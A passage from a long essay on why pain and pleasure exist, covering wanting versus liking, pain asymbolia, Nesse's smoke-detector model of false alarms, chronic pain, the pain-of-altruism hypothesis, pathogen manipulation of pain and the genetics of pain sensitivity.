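A small drug study from 1991 comes closer to the right test than the experiments with hidden symbols, because it both varied the reward and measured the feeling. Richard Lamb and colleagues let men with a history of heroin use press a lever to earn an injection of morphine or a placebo, and asked them to rate how each injection made them feel. The men kept working for the lowest dose of morphine but largely stopped working for the placebo, although their ratings did not distinguish the two. This dose evidently rewarded the pressing without any pleasure that the men reported. However, it may have caused a pleasure too slight to show up on a questionnaire, and men with this history are not typical learners.

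In a 2005 experiment, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice, then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but reported no change in mood. The positive or negative value of the faces had apparently altered their behaviour without producing a feeling they could describe. However, the experiment did not involve learning, and people can misjudge their own mood.

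### Wanting without liking

Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, showed that an animal can pursue a reward without enjoying it. He measured animals' enjoyment by their facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in part of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but when sugar solution ran into their mouths they licked their lips as much as before. In 2003 Berridge and others studied mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between their nerve cells. These mice went after a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

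Berridge calls the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the reaction to receiving it "liking". He uses quotation marks because he means measurable processes, either of which might occur without a conscious feeling. "Liking" depends much less on dopamine than on the brain's own opioids, acting in a few very small areas.

The two usually go together, since animals mostly want what they have liked. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge separated them completely. They taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, intensely salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to put the rats' bodies into a state of severe salt shortage, which these animals had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, before tasting the salt again.

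The rats' only experience of the salt had been unpleasant, so nothing they had felt about it could have made the lever attractive. This counts against Moncoucy and colleagues' view that felt pleasure is the primary source of information about what is worth pursuing. The rats may still have felt a strong craving, so the result does not show motivation without any feeling.

The facial reactions are also weaker evidence of pleasure than they seem. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed that rats still lick and gape in the usual way after surgeons disconnect most of the brain above the brainstem. So lip-licking may not indicate felt pleasure, and Berridge does not claim that it always does. His results still rule out a simple version of the evolutionary account, in which pleasure exists because it drives animals towards food, because the drive can be strong when the signs of pleasure are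 absent and weak when they are normal. Pleasure might instead help the animal update how much a food is worth, but it is again unclear whether that updating has to be felt.

### Pain that does not bother the patient

A similar separation occurs in pain. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a condition they called pain asymbolia in a patient with brain damage. She could tell a sharp touch from a dull one all over her body, but seemed indifferent to pain and injured herself. *Pain asymbolia*, a German review of the history, credits Schilder with eleven cases between 1928 and 1930 and suggests that doctors may now overlook the condition. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* gives a total of about 30 reported cases.

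Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described the best-known group, six stroke patients, in 1988. The patients recognised painful stimuli as painful but hardly reacted to them, and appeared unable to learn to protect themselves. Unlike the children in Pakistan who lacked Nav1.7, they had working nociceptors, and signals from them reached the brain. Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that pain is useful because its unpleasantness makes the person care about damage, and that detecting the damage isn't enough.

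A stroke destroys brain tissue that may produce both the unpleasantness of pain and the unfelt signals that drive self-protection. The patients' failure to protect themselves could be due to the loss of either. The condition shows that people can recognise pain without minding it, but it does not show that minding pain is what makes people protect themselves.

The location of the damage responsible is also uncertain. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, disconnects the areas that register touch and pain from those that produce emotion. All six of Berthier's patients had damage there. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage often spread to neighbouring areas, and that no later study has reproduced the finding. The patient it describes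 had lost most of the insula and two other regions associated with emotion, on both sides of the brain, but still found pain distressing.

Philosophers disagree about what the patients experience. Nikola Grahek thought they feel pain without its unpleasantness, which would mean that ordinary pain has two separable parts. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. Berthier's patients partly support this view, because they also failed to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain. Klein compares the condition to depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from their own experiences. *Pain suffering and the self* develops this comparison, but in its account the detachment in asymbolia is specifically from pain.

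Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind reply in *Pain asymbolia is not pain* (2023) that the clinical evidence does not show that these patients feel pain at all, and they recommend drawing no large conclusions until there is more evidence. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, find their reasons fairly weak, but agree that the dispute depends on whether asymbolia is one specific deficit or part of a wider syndrome. Caution is justified because Schilder and Stengel's patient had aphasia, a loss of language, so nobody could question her closely about what she felt. The disagreement is also partly about whether the word "pain" covers a sensation that is not unpleasant.

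### Programs that learn from reward

Artificial reinforcement learners use the same kind of signal without any nerves. They have learned to play Go and to control robots from numbers that stand for good and bad outcomes. Kolodny and colleagues used the self-driving car to argue that motivation needs no feeling, and Moncoucy and colleagues say that such a system registers its reward but does not care about it. Tomasik, however, as a functionalist, takes seriously the idea that even simple reinforcement learners have very faint feelings. The programs' learning can be fully explained in terms of numbers and updates, without mentioning feelings. But this would show that reward works unfelt only if we already knew that the programs feel nothing, and the main reasons for believing that come from theories about consciousness, not from how well the programs learn.

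### Open-ended learning as a marker of consciousness

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka accept that simple learning can be unconscious, but argue that a richer kind, which they call unlimited associative learning, requires consciousness. An animal capable of it can learn about a new combination of features, such as a flower's colour, shape and scent, even when no single feature predicts anything. It can also connect a cue with an outcome that comes some time later, build on what it has learned, and change its behaviour when the value of something changes. There are more possible combinations than any animal could learn in its lifetime.

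Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this kind of learning as a marker of consciousness, not as consciousness itself. To learn this way, an animal has to combine its senses into a single picture, hold information in memory for a while, attend to some things over others, evaluate them, and distinguish its own body from the world. Many researchers think an animal with all these abilities would be conscious. Most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and octopuses and their relatives seem able to learn this way, so Ginsburg and Jablonka think consciousness first appeared during the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago.

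Ginsburg and Jablonka's account fits the spinal experiments well. A severed cord can learn to hold a leg up, but it cannot learn an arbitrary action for an arbitrary reward, so the theory allows it to learn without feeling. The account fits the hidden-symbol experiments less well. People needed to notice only the shape of a symbol, which is too simple to count as unlimited learning, so on this account they might have managed it unconsciously. Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that in people even this simpler learning depends on consciousness. Alternatively, people may have failed to learn because a hidden symbol produces only a weak signal, which would leave Ginsburg and Jablonka's dividing line at unlimited learning.

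In 2021 the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine questioned whether unlimited learning can serve as a marker of consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka model their argument on the study of life's origins, where the ability to pass on endless hereditary variations indicates that a system also has the other features of living things. But biologists can identify those features by examining undisputed cases of life and non-life. Researchers agree much less about which abilities consciousness requires, and they have drawn up their lists mainly from humans, who have all of them at once.

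The marker may also miss some feelings. A newborn baby or a person with severe dementia learns poorly but appears to suffer from pain. Ginsburg and Jablonka can reply that an animal with unlimited learning is probably conscious, while an animal without it may or may not be. That is a sensible answer, but it means that feeling could have appeared before this kind of learning, which then would not explain where feeling came from.

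The theory also leaves open whether feeling pain helps animals learn. Even if every animal with open-ended learning feels pain and no other animal does, the feeling could be a by-product of the learning.

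## Why is so much pain stronger or longer than it needs to be?

Much pain does no good to the person who has it. Headaches usually occur without any injury, and a strained back can hurt enough to keep someone awake, though losing sleep does not help it heal. People take painkillers every day, mostly without harm, and Nesse and Schulkin treat this as a sign that the pain was often more than the body needed. Selection can still favour a pain system that often misfires, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed injury.

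### Cheap alarms and expensive injuries

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares pain to a smoke detector. A detector that goes off for burnt toast is a nuisance, but one that never did might miss a fire. Nesse argues in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) that coughing, vomiting, anxiety and pain all follow this pattern, because each usually does little harm compared with the disaster it can prevent.

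Suppose an animal feels a twinge in its leg, which may or may not mean that the leg is about to give way. Resting costs the animal C, for example in lost food. If the leg really is in danger and the animal keeps running, it loses H. Call the probability of danger p. If resting prevents all of the harm, the animal loses C by resting and, on average, pH by carrying on. It does better to rest when

pH > C, or p > C/H

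With C = 1 and H = 100, the threshold is 1 per cent. Out of 100 twinges that each carry this risk, on average 99 are false alarms. Resting every time loses the animal 100 in total, as much as the one real injury would. At any higher risk, the animal gains by resting, even though most of the alarms may still be false.

The figure of 99 in 100 applies only to alarms at the threshold. Many twinges carry a much higher risk, so the share of false alarms among all responses is lower. Nesse calculated this share in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* for a danger that does 1,000 times as much harm as the response. He assumed that dangerous cues are stronger on average than harmless ones, but that their strengths overlap.

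| Share of cues that signal real danger | Gap between the average harmless and dangerous cue | False alarms among all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 standard deviations | 50% |
| 10% | 2 standard deviations | 89% |
| 10% | 4 standard deviations | 65% |

In the first case, the animal responds to more than 99 per cent of harmless cues, and only half of its responses are false alarms because half of the cues are dangerous. Better information reduces false alarms, as the last row shows, but does not eliminate them. Nesse found no measurements of how much harmless and dangerous cues overlap for any of the body's defences. His calculation therefore shows that a well-designed pain system could produce many false alarms, but not how many to expect.

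Pain also varies in strength, and here Nesse uses a different model. A little pain is enough to stop someone walking on a cut foot, and twice as much would not protect the foot twice as well. In one of his examples, the burden of a defence rises steadily with its level, L, while the remaining harm falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

total loss = 0.05L + 1/(L + 0.1)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.44, when L is about 4.4. It rises to 0.75 three units below that level, but only to 0.50 three units above it. For an animal that cannot set its pain exactly right, an error of this size therefore adds about five times as much loss if it is towards too little pain, so selection should favour a bias towards too much. The numbers are arbitrary, and the conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. The curve for fever can have the opposite shape, because a very high temperature may cause seizures.

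### What false alarms cannot excuse

The simple rule applies only when the response prevents all of the harm. If resting prevents only half of it, the threshold doubles to 2 per cent, and if resting prevents none, no level of risk justifies the alarm. The principle therefore can't explain why it was worth feeling agony from a kidney stone, which our ancestors could do nothing about, or burning pain from an inherited fault in a sodium channel. It also explains short pains much better than long ones. If an alarm does 1 unit of harm per day and the injury it guards against would do 100, then after 100 days the alarm has done as much harm as the injury would have.

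The safety of painkillers is weaker evidence that pain is excessive than it seems, because people who take them often have beds, shoes and antibiotics to protect them. Even so, Nesse and Schulkin report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster. Similarly, Nesse says that suppressing a surgical patient's cough too much can lead to pneumonia.

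The rule also treats each decision as if it were the only one. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that must build up ten units of energy before it can breed. It uses one unit per time step and takes in two if it forages. It dies if it forages when a predator is present or if its reserves run out. In the standard model, an animal should flee more readily when predators are more common, but in this one it should flee less readily, because an animal that hid from every suspicious noise would grow hungry and have to take the same risk later. When the researchers added a constant risk of death from other causes, the best level of caution first rose with the number of predators and then fell.

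Trimmer and colleagues studied predators, but their reasoning may also apply to pain, because resting an injury uses up reserves too. An animal that is often in danger of injury may therefore do better to ignore some twinges. Their result is consistent with many false alarms, but it undermines the assumption that an alarm should always be more sensitive when there is more danger.

### When pain lowers its own threshold

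The sensitisation that seems to have protected the injured squid also makes a warm shower sting sunburnt skin. Some of it happens in the nociceptors themselves, many of which have a channel called TRPV1 that opens in response to painful heat and makes the cell fire. Walters, Crook and colleagues note in *Persistent nociceptor hyperactivity as a painful evolutionary adaptation* that inflammation can lower the channel's threshold to around normal body temperature. The tissue may then hurt without any heat from outside.

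Injury also makes the nociceptors of the marine snail *Aplysia* more sensitive. In an experiment Walters describes, nociceptors beside a wound still responded to lighter pressure than usual one to three weeks later, while those further away responded normally. Sensitisation can also involve the central nervous system. Adult fruit flies that had lost a leg jumped away from heat at a lower temperature than usual for at least three weeks, because signals from the injury had killed nerve cells that normally restrain the escape response.

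Sensitisation around a wound fits Nesse's rule well. A knock that would not harm healthy skin can reopen a cut, so the same knock is more likely to cause harm near a wound. As the wound heals, harm becomes less likely, and the pain threshold should rise again.

But pain can itself cause sensitisation. Nesse and Schulkin point out that any defence that becomes easier to set off each time it goes off can feed on itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each episode of pain sensitises the nervous system enough to cause g further episodes on average. If g is less than 1, one injury leads to a total of

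1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

episodes. That comes to two if g is 0.5 and ten if g is 0.9. If g reaches 1, nothing in the process brings it to an end. A fairly small difference in sensitivity could therefore separate a person whose sore back recovers from one whose back hurts for years.

Nesse suggests that panic disorder develops in this way. People who have a panic attack react as if they had met a real danger, which makes another attack more likely. For pain, he and Schulkin speculate that selection has produced safeguards against runaway sensitisation, and that chronic pain may start when these fail or drugs disrupt them. In rats, repeated doses of opioids after surgery made pain last longer, which is consistent with drugs disrupting the safeguards. Researchers have paid much more attention to how sensitisation starts than to how it stops.

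### Is chronic pain a malfunction?

Doctors usually call pain chronic when it lasts more than three months. In the 2023 United States National Health Interview Survey, about 24 per cent of adults reported pain on most days or every day over the previous three months, and 8.5 per cent had chronic pain that often limited their life or work. Price and Ray's *Recent advances toward understanding the mysteries of the acute to chronic pain* gives an older, higher estimate of up to a third of the population. According to Nesse and Schulkin, one American in ten reports severe chronic back pain.

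Most clinicians regard chronic pain as a malfunction, since it can continue long after the tissue has healed. The physiologist Edgar Walters thinks that some of its mechanisms are adaptations. A severe injury can leave an animal slow or weak for months, or for life, and predators and rivals may take advantage. If its nociceptors keep firing, the animal stays watchful while it remains vulnerable. His paper *Evolutionary insights into mechanisms that drive persistent pain* adds that selection may have favoured several overlapping mechanisms, so that sensitivity would last even if the injured area lost some of its nerve supply. That could be why chronic pain is so hard to treat, because a drug that blocks one mechanism leaves the others working.

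Nociceptors can fire without a signal from injured tissue. Their cell bodies lie in clusters beside the spine. When doctors applied the anaesthetic lidocaine to the clusters that had served an amputated limb, the patient's phantom limb pain quickly faded, and the effect was reversible. This shows that activity in these cells can keep pain going, but it doesn't show that the activity was ever useful.

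Walters and colleagues argue that lasting pain is useful, based on how nociceptors change. A nociceptor fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold. It can begin to fire by itself if its resting voltage moves towards the threshold, if the threshold moves towards the resting voltage, or if random fluctuations grow large enough to close the gap. Researchers have found all three changes in rodents with lasting pain and in cells from cancer patients with compressed nerve roots. In the patients, almost all the changed cells served parts of the body that hurt.

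Such coordinated changes are only modest evidence that selection built a mechanism for the purpose, because one disturbance of the cell's ion channels could affect all three properties at once. Walters and colleagues acknowledge that the firing might just be a side effect of damage.

They also expect lasting activity in nociceptors to matter less to species that rarely survive an attack or rarely face one. Nobody has reported it in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which lives for about 20 days, and it seems unlikely in naked mole-rats, which live in burrows that few predators enter. But researchers have not directly tested whether injury causes it in mole-rats, and mole-rat nociceptors are also unusual for reasons that may have more to do with carbon dioxide than with predators.

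The most serious gap in the case is that neither the squid nor the mouse results cover pain that lasts for years, such as a human backache that goes on for ten. The squid met the fish six hours after being injured, and recordings showed that squid nociceptors kept firing by themselves for at least 24 hours. Mice with lasting nerve pain were warier of the smell of predators, but they never encountered a predator. The burden of pain also grows over years. Williams points out that lasting pain suppresses activity and appetite, and that many animals cannot go long without looking for food.

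In *Exaptation and Evolutionary Adaptation in Nociceptor Mechanisms Driving Persistent Pain*, Walters (2023) describes mechanisms that once improved survival but harm people today. Some of them evolved from older responses to damage within cells. In *Nociceptors as chronic drivers of pain and hyperreflexia after spinal cord injury*, Walters (2012) proposes that a spinal cord injury may trigger the wrong response because it produces much the same signals as a severe wound elsewhere in the body. This response makes nociceptors highly active, potentially permanently.

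The two sides can therefore agree that a patient's pain is useless. They disagree about whether evolution ever favoured pain that lasts for months, or whether such pain has always been a failure of mechanisms that evolved for shorter use. To find out, researchers could injure animals, wait for months, silence the nociceptors in half of them and compare how many survive among predators. Even if more of the animals with active nociceptors survived, the result would apply mainly to pain after serious injury, and much chronic back pain begins without such an injury.

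### An old system in new conditions

Some of this pain may arise because the pain system now operates in conditions it did not evolve in. *Peripheral Neuroinflammation and Pain* describes how better care for accidents, joint problems and cancer has left many survivors with chronic pain. Chemotherapy, for example, can prolong a patient's life but leave them with lasting pain, and it is too recent for natural selection to have adapted human pain to it. But long survival after serious injury is not entirely new. A Neanderthal man whose skeleton was found in Shanidar Cave, in Iraq, had lived for years after injuries took away the use of his right arm.

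Chronic pain is also more common in older people. In the American survey, about one in eight adults under 30 reported it, compared with more than one in three aged 65 and over. Some of our ancestors reached old age, but by then they had usually had all their children. A gene variant that made worn joints hurt more at 70 would have had little effect on how many descendants they left, except through the help they gave their children and grandchildren.

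Comfort may also prolong pain. Williams discusses the idea that an injured wild animal soon has to get up and find food, which prompts its brain to reduce the pain. People and their pets can rest for weeks if others feed them. Voluntary and forced exercise both reduce sensitisation in rodents, so prolonged rest may allow pain to continue. This is a plausible explanation for some back pain, but Williams says evidence for it is hard to obtain.

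Nesse and Schulkin list other possible changes. Modern people get fewer everyday cuts and bruises and take more painkillers. Women also have many more menstrual cycles than their ancestors did, which might contribute to chronic pelvic pain. But back and joint pain are common everywhere, and researchers would need good studies of pain among hunter-gatherers to show how much modern life has added. *Reconfiguring Pain Interpretation Within a Social Model of Health* (2025) finds "extraordinarily little scholarship" on the subject.

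### Pain that brings help

Human pain may also have evolved to be stronger because other people could help. Finlay and Syal (2014) propose in *The pain of altruism* that many things hurt humans but not our close primate relatives, because ancestors who asked for help survived in greater numbers than the "thick-skinned or the stoic".

Barbara Finlay, a psychologist at Cornell University, had the idea while working in Brazil, next to a room where owl monkeys recovered from caesareans. According to *Uniquely human 'pain of altruism' recruits help in childbirth* (Segelken, 2015), the monkeys were sitting up, climbing and eating within hours. Finlay's own recovery from a caesarean had taken days or weeks.

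Childbirth is the main test of the proposal. The cervix widens for hours before a birth. Finlay and Syal say that this does no particular damage, but it reliably comes before the birth, which can kill both mother and child. They suggest that the widening became painful because women who called for help early, and their babies, were more likely to survive.

The usual explanation for the pain of human birth is that babies have large heads and walking upright has changed the shape of the pelvis. Finlay and Syal, quoted in Ben West's 2019 post *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists?*, reply that difficult births are not unique to humans. Among monkeys, marmosets have the tightest fit between head and pelvis and the highest death rate at birth. They add that large hoofed animals give birth to young with very large heads and show little distress.

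But an animal may be in pain without showing it. A deer that cried out while giving birth would attract predators, so selection might have suppressed the crying but not the pain. The same could be true of a monkey after surgery. The claim that labour does no damage before the birth also leaves out the womb's contractions, which can restrict the blood supply to its muscle and may hurt for that reason.

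Another difficulty is explaining why people would feel more pain instead of just complaining more. One commenter on West's post suggests that human language makes pain hard to fake, because other people can ask questions and notice inconsistencies, and someone who is really in pain can more easily give a convincing account. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the feeling itself affects what people say, which an evolutionary account has to establish.

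Onlookers do not always help, either. Williams notes that people often underestimate or doubt others' pain, perhaps because they are alert to cheats, and that people with chronic pain often feel that nobody believes them. In other species, reports of adults helping wounded adults are only anecdotal, so it is not obvious how calling for help would first have benefited the caller. Such calls may have grown out of parents' care for their young. People do tend to hide pain from strangers and show it to those they trust, which fits Finlay and Syal's proposal fairly well.

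The proposal cannot explain all strong pain. Commenters on West's post mention cluster headaches, which are extraordinarily painful although nobody could do much about them in the past. A sprained ankle is worth resting even if nobody else knows it is sprained. Finlay (2019), in *The neuroscience of vision and pain*, suggests more narrowly that social species may have evolved stronger pain where showing it reliably brought useful help.

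Some evidence suggests that human nociceptors are unusually sensitive. Walters and colleagues report that they all carry TRPV1, compared with about half of rodent nociceptors, and that they seem to fire more easily. But most of the comparisons are with rats and mice, so the difference may have arisen long before humans did. The best evidence would be that, without modern medicine, women with more painful labours had more surviving children, but no one has shown this.

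### Pain that benefits another organism

A pain system that is easily triggered is also easy for other organisms to exploit. The capsaicin in chillies opens TRPV1, so a chilli burns the mouth without heating it. Birds do not react to capsaicin. In 2001 Joshua Tewksbury and Gary Nabhan found that chilli seeds could still germinate after birds had eaten them, but not after small rodents had. The burning therefore seems to deter animals that destroy the seeds, while leaving the fruit for animals that spread them.

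Venomous animals exploit the same system. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens*, a 2025 review, explains that melittin, a component of honeybee venom, causes most of the pain of a sting and causes the ion channel TRPV1 to open. The pain lets a bee deter an animal many times its size. Venom spitting evolved three times in snakes, each time with an increase in toxins that activate pain nerves. A stonefish or stingray sting often hurts far more than the wound would suggest, which gives the fish time to escape.

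The pain of a venomous sting is excessive for the size of the wound, but it may still help the victim learn to avoid being stung again, which is useful because some venoms are dangerous and a second sting could be worse. Losing the pain response would be risky, since the same nerves also detect burns and cuts. Grasshopper mice avoid this problem because their ion channels respond differently to one venom.

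Microbes and parasites have more often evolved ways to reduce pain. Nociceptors warn the brain, but when they detect microbes, they also release chemicals that attract immune cells and prepare surrounding tissue to resist infection. An organism that silences them may therefore escape both the host's attention and its immune system. The bacterium that causes leprosy damages sensory nerves. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* reduces pain signals from the gut by activating opioid receptors, and an opioid-blocking drug reverses the effect. Early in an infection, the cold-sore virus makes pain nerves less excitable, which also helps the virus multiply.

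A few organisms seem to benefit from causing pain. *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which can cause flesh-eating disease, makes a toxin that causes severe pain by activating nociceptors. The nociceptors release CGRP, which suppresses the immune response to the bacterium. With other microbes, such as *Salmonella*, CGRP helps the host instead. Pain from an infection may also be a side effect that benefits neither the microbe nor the host.

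The Guinea worm is a more speculative example. When the adult female is ready to release her larvae, she comes out through the skin and causes intense burning. People often put the leg in cold water for relief, and the worm releases her larvae there, where they can infect the small crustaceans they need for their next stage of development. This helps the worm, but the burning may not have evolved for that purpose, since breaking through skin would probably hurt anyway.

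If pain nerves help to fight infection, blocking pain could raise the risk of infection. The 2025 review cites a study in which patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, had three times the rate of serious infection if they took opioids. But sicker patients may need more opioids, and these drugs also act directly on white blood cells, so pain relief may not be the cause.

The review also suggests that hosts may have evolved to adjust their pain sensitivity in response to such interference. A more sensitive system would be harder for a microbe to suppress but would also produce more unnecessary pain when no microbe was present. No one has yet measured how much of ordinary human pain, if any, comes from this conflict.

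## How can reshuffled genes and reused brain parts produce feelings that serve nothing?

A false alarm is useless, but it comes from a system whose alarms are useful on average. Some feelings may not be useful even on average. A child can inherit a combination of gene variants that makes ordinary life painful, although selection never favoured that combination. This could explain why a few people have pains that most people never feel. Some feelings that nearly everyone has could arise because an old brain circuit was reused for a new function and still produces the old feeling.

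### Eight copies out of eight

People carry two copies of most genes and pass on one, at random, to each child. Genetic recombination reshuffles the parents' gene variants into new combinations in each child. Selection favours a variant that does well on average across all the combinations it appears in, even if some of those combinations are very bad.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that four genes on different chromosomes each have a variant that makes a person slightly more sensitive to pain. Two parents each carry one copy of the variant at all four genes, so each has four sensitivity-raising copies out of a possible eight, and neither has any trouble. At any one gene, their child has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the variant from the mother and a 1 in 2 chance of getting it from the father, so the chance of getting both is 1/4. The chance of getting both copies at all four genes is

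(1/4)⁴ = 1/256

The average child gets four copies, like the parents, and about 93 per cent get between two and six. But 1 in 256 gets all eight, and another 1 in 256 gets none and may feel too little pain.

Selection does not necessarily remove such variants. They might, for example, raise the expected number of offspring by 1 per cent in children who inherit some copies but not all, and halve it in children who inherit all eight. The average child of these parents would still gain about 0.8 per cent, so the variants could spread. As they became more common, more children would inherit the full set and the average gain would shrink.

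Variants of this kind exist, though the known example is milder. Faux, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal introgression in SCN9A impacts mechanical pain sensitivity*, studied three changes in the sodium channel Nav1.7 that some people inherited from Neanderthals. Among 1,623 healthy Colombians, people with these changes felt pain from a lighter mechanical stimulus after mustard oil had sensitised the skin, and the effects appeared to add up across the variants. The researchers found no clear association with the other five kinds of pain threshold they measured.

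Real inheritance differs from the illustration because the three changes lie close together in one gene, so they are usually inherited together. Two of them almost never separate. In a wider Latin American sample, about 11 per cent of chromosomes carried all three changes, 19 per cent only one, and 67 per cent none. Nobody knows whether the variants became common in the Americas because they were useful or because a small founding population happened to carry them.

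The sickle-cell gene is the standard case in which the same variant helps or harms depending on what it is combined with. One copy protects against malaria. Two copies cause a disease in which misshapen blood cells block small vessels, with terrible pain and often an early death. If people with no copy lose a fraction t of their expected offspring to malaria, and people with two copies lose a fraction s, the variant settles at a frequency of

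q = t/(s + t)

With t at 0.1 and s at 1, q is about 0.09, and roughly one child in 120 is born with the disease. The gene stays common because it protects other people, and the pain of these children does not help maintain it.

Contestabile (2007), in *The Biological Evolution of Pain*, generalises from cases like sickle-cell disease and proposes that the same gene variant can produce either senseless pain or a better-adapted person, depending on which other variants are inherited with it. The genetics is sound, but in sickle-cell disease the pain system works normally and responds to real damage. The example therefore does not show that variants affecting the pain system itself have persisted because they help in other combinations.

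### Mutations that make warmth burn

Recombination rearranges existing gene variants, while mutation adds new ones. Some of the clearest cases of useless pain come from single mutations in SCN9A, the gene for the Nav1.7 channel, that make the channel too active. Children with no working copies of the gene feel no pain.

Baker and Nassar (2020), in *Painful and painless mutations of SCN9A and SCN11A voltage-gated sodium channels*, describe several resulting conditions. In inherited erythromelalgia, warmth or walking triggers attacks of burning pain in the feet and hands, which turn red and hot. The first mutation linked to the condition makes the channel open at a voltage about 12 millivolts closer to the cell's resting level, so a much smaller disturbance can make a nociceptor fire. In paroxysmal extreme pain disorder, the channel opens at the normal voltage but does not shut properly, so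 current keeps leaking in. This can cause severe burning pain in the rectum, eyes or jaw after ordinary events such as a bowel movement or a yawn.

A single faulty copy of the gene is enough to cause either condition. Many people with erythromelalgia cool their feet in iced water to relieve the pain. This can break down the skin and let in infection, so the pain leads to the kind of injury that pain normally prevents.

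Such mutations can persist because new ones replace those that selection removes. Suppose that a fraction μ of gene copies acquire a harmful mutation in each generation, and that people with one mutated copy have, on average, a fraction s fewer children. If the mutation makes up a share q of all copies, selection removes about sq of them per generation. The two processes balance when

sq = μ, or q = μ/s

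Because each person has two copies, about 2μ/s of the population is affected. If μ is one in a million and the condition halves the number of children, 4 people per million are affected. If it reduces the number by only 1 per cent, 200 per million are. Selection keeps removing the mutations that cause the pain, but the pain persists because new ones keep arising. This is called mutation-selection balance.

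A mildly harmful mutation also lasts longer. In a population of constant size, each carrier leaves on average 1 − s new carriers, so one mutation affects a total of

1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s

people before it dies out. That is two people if s is a half, and a hundred if s is 1 per cent.

The mutations behind erythromelalgia can be inherited or new. In *Gene variants associated with pediatric-onset erythromelalgia*, Yonas, Ocay and colleagues (2026) analysed the genes of 62 patients whose symptoms began in childhood. Six had SCN9A variants, although it is uncertain whether two of these variants cause disease. Five of the six had inherited the variant from their mothers, and in the sixth it was new. *Pediatric erythromelalgia from multidisciplinary perspectives*, a review of published childhood cases, lists 26 patients with one particular SCN9A change, and doctors had confirmed the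 same change in relatives of 24 of them. Burning pain from childhood evidently does not stop people from having children, so s may be well below 1, though no one has measured it.

Yonas and colleagues report that between 65 and 85 per cent of people with erythromelalgia lack a harmful SCN9A variant. They found candidate variants in other genes, including PRDM12. Loss of both copies of this gene causes insensitivity to pain. One 21-year-old woman with an extra copy of part of PRDM12 had often burnt herself because she felt heat poorly, yet she also had widespread nerve pain. If the gene is responsible, which remains unproven, a single fault can make a person feel too little pain from heat and also cause nerve pain.

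### What twins and genomes add

Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in a particular population, that comes from genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their gene variants and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings,

heritability ≈ 2 × (similarity of identical twins − similarity of fraternal twins)

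where similarity is a correlation. If identical twins correlate at 0.50 for some kind of pain and fraternal twins at 0.35, the estimate is 30 per cent.

Twin studies put the heritability of migraine and of chronic widespread pain at around 50 per cent, and that of back and neck pain at about 35 per cent. *Genetic and Environmental Risk for Chronic Pain* cites a study of 2,195 extended Scottish families that put the figure for severe chronic pain at 30 per cent. *Is the Experience of Thermal Pain Genetics Dependent?* (Horjales-Araujo and Dahl, 2015) reports that, in the laboratory, genes may explain more than 60 per cent of the variation in how people respond to holding a hand in icy water, but only 26 per cent for painful heat. Nesse and Schulkin add that people who are very sensitive to heat pain are not reliably sensitive to painful pressure. People therefore seem to inherit several settings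 for pain rather than one general setting, and a child's combination of genes could get any of them wrong.

We can't tell from these figures whether pain is an adaptation. Eyes are a product of selection, but differences in the number of eyes people have are due little to inheritance, because nearly everyone is born with two. A high figure for back pain means that people differ genetically in their risk, which could reflect past usefulness, harmful mutations, or variants that never mattered.

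Genome-wide studies look for these variants by comparing hundreds of thousands of places in the genome across very large numbers of people and recording where one version is more common in those with a condition. In *Gene discovery and pleiotropic architecture of chronic pain*, Toikumo, Davis and colleagues (2025) combined data from 1,235,695 people of European ancestry. They found 343 independent signals associated with chronic pain and estimated that about 11,000 variants contribute to it. The imaginary four-gene child is therefore far too simple a model for common chronic pain. With thousands of variants involved, most people inherit a middling number of unfavourable ones, and hardly anyone gets an extreme set by chance. Those at the high end have many slightly unfavourable variants, and often an injury or illness as well.

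The common variants in the study explained 5 to 7 per cent of the differences in chronic pain, much less than the twin and family estimates. Part of the gap may come from rare variants, which such studies mostly miss, and part from combining different definitions of pain. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability, because identical twins may grow up in more similar surroundings than fraternal twins.

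These results have at least two possible evolutionary explanations. One, suggested by Jelle Vehof and Frances Williams in *Chronic Widespread Pain and Fibromyalgia Syndrome*, is that high sensitivity to pain was once an advantage and now predisposes people to chronic pain. Another is that each variant is slightly harmful or neutral, and selection is too weak to remove thousands of them faster than mutation supplies them. Deciding between the two would require evidence about how the variants affected how many children people had in the past. A variant might also have spread or persisted for reasons unrelated to pain, because many of them affect other traits. Toikumo and colleagues estimate that chronic pain shares most of its variants with depression and insomnia.

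### Does rejection hurt because a burn does?

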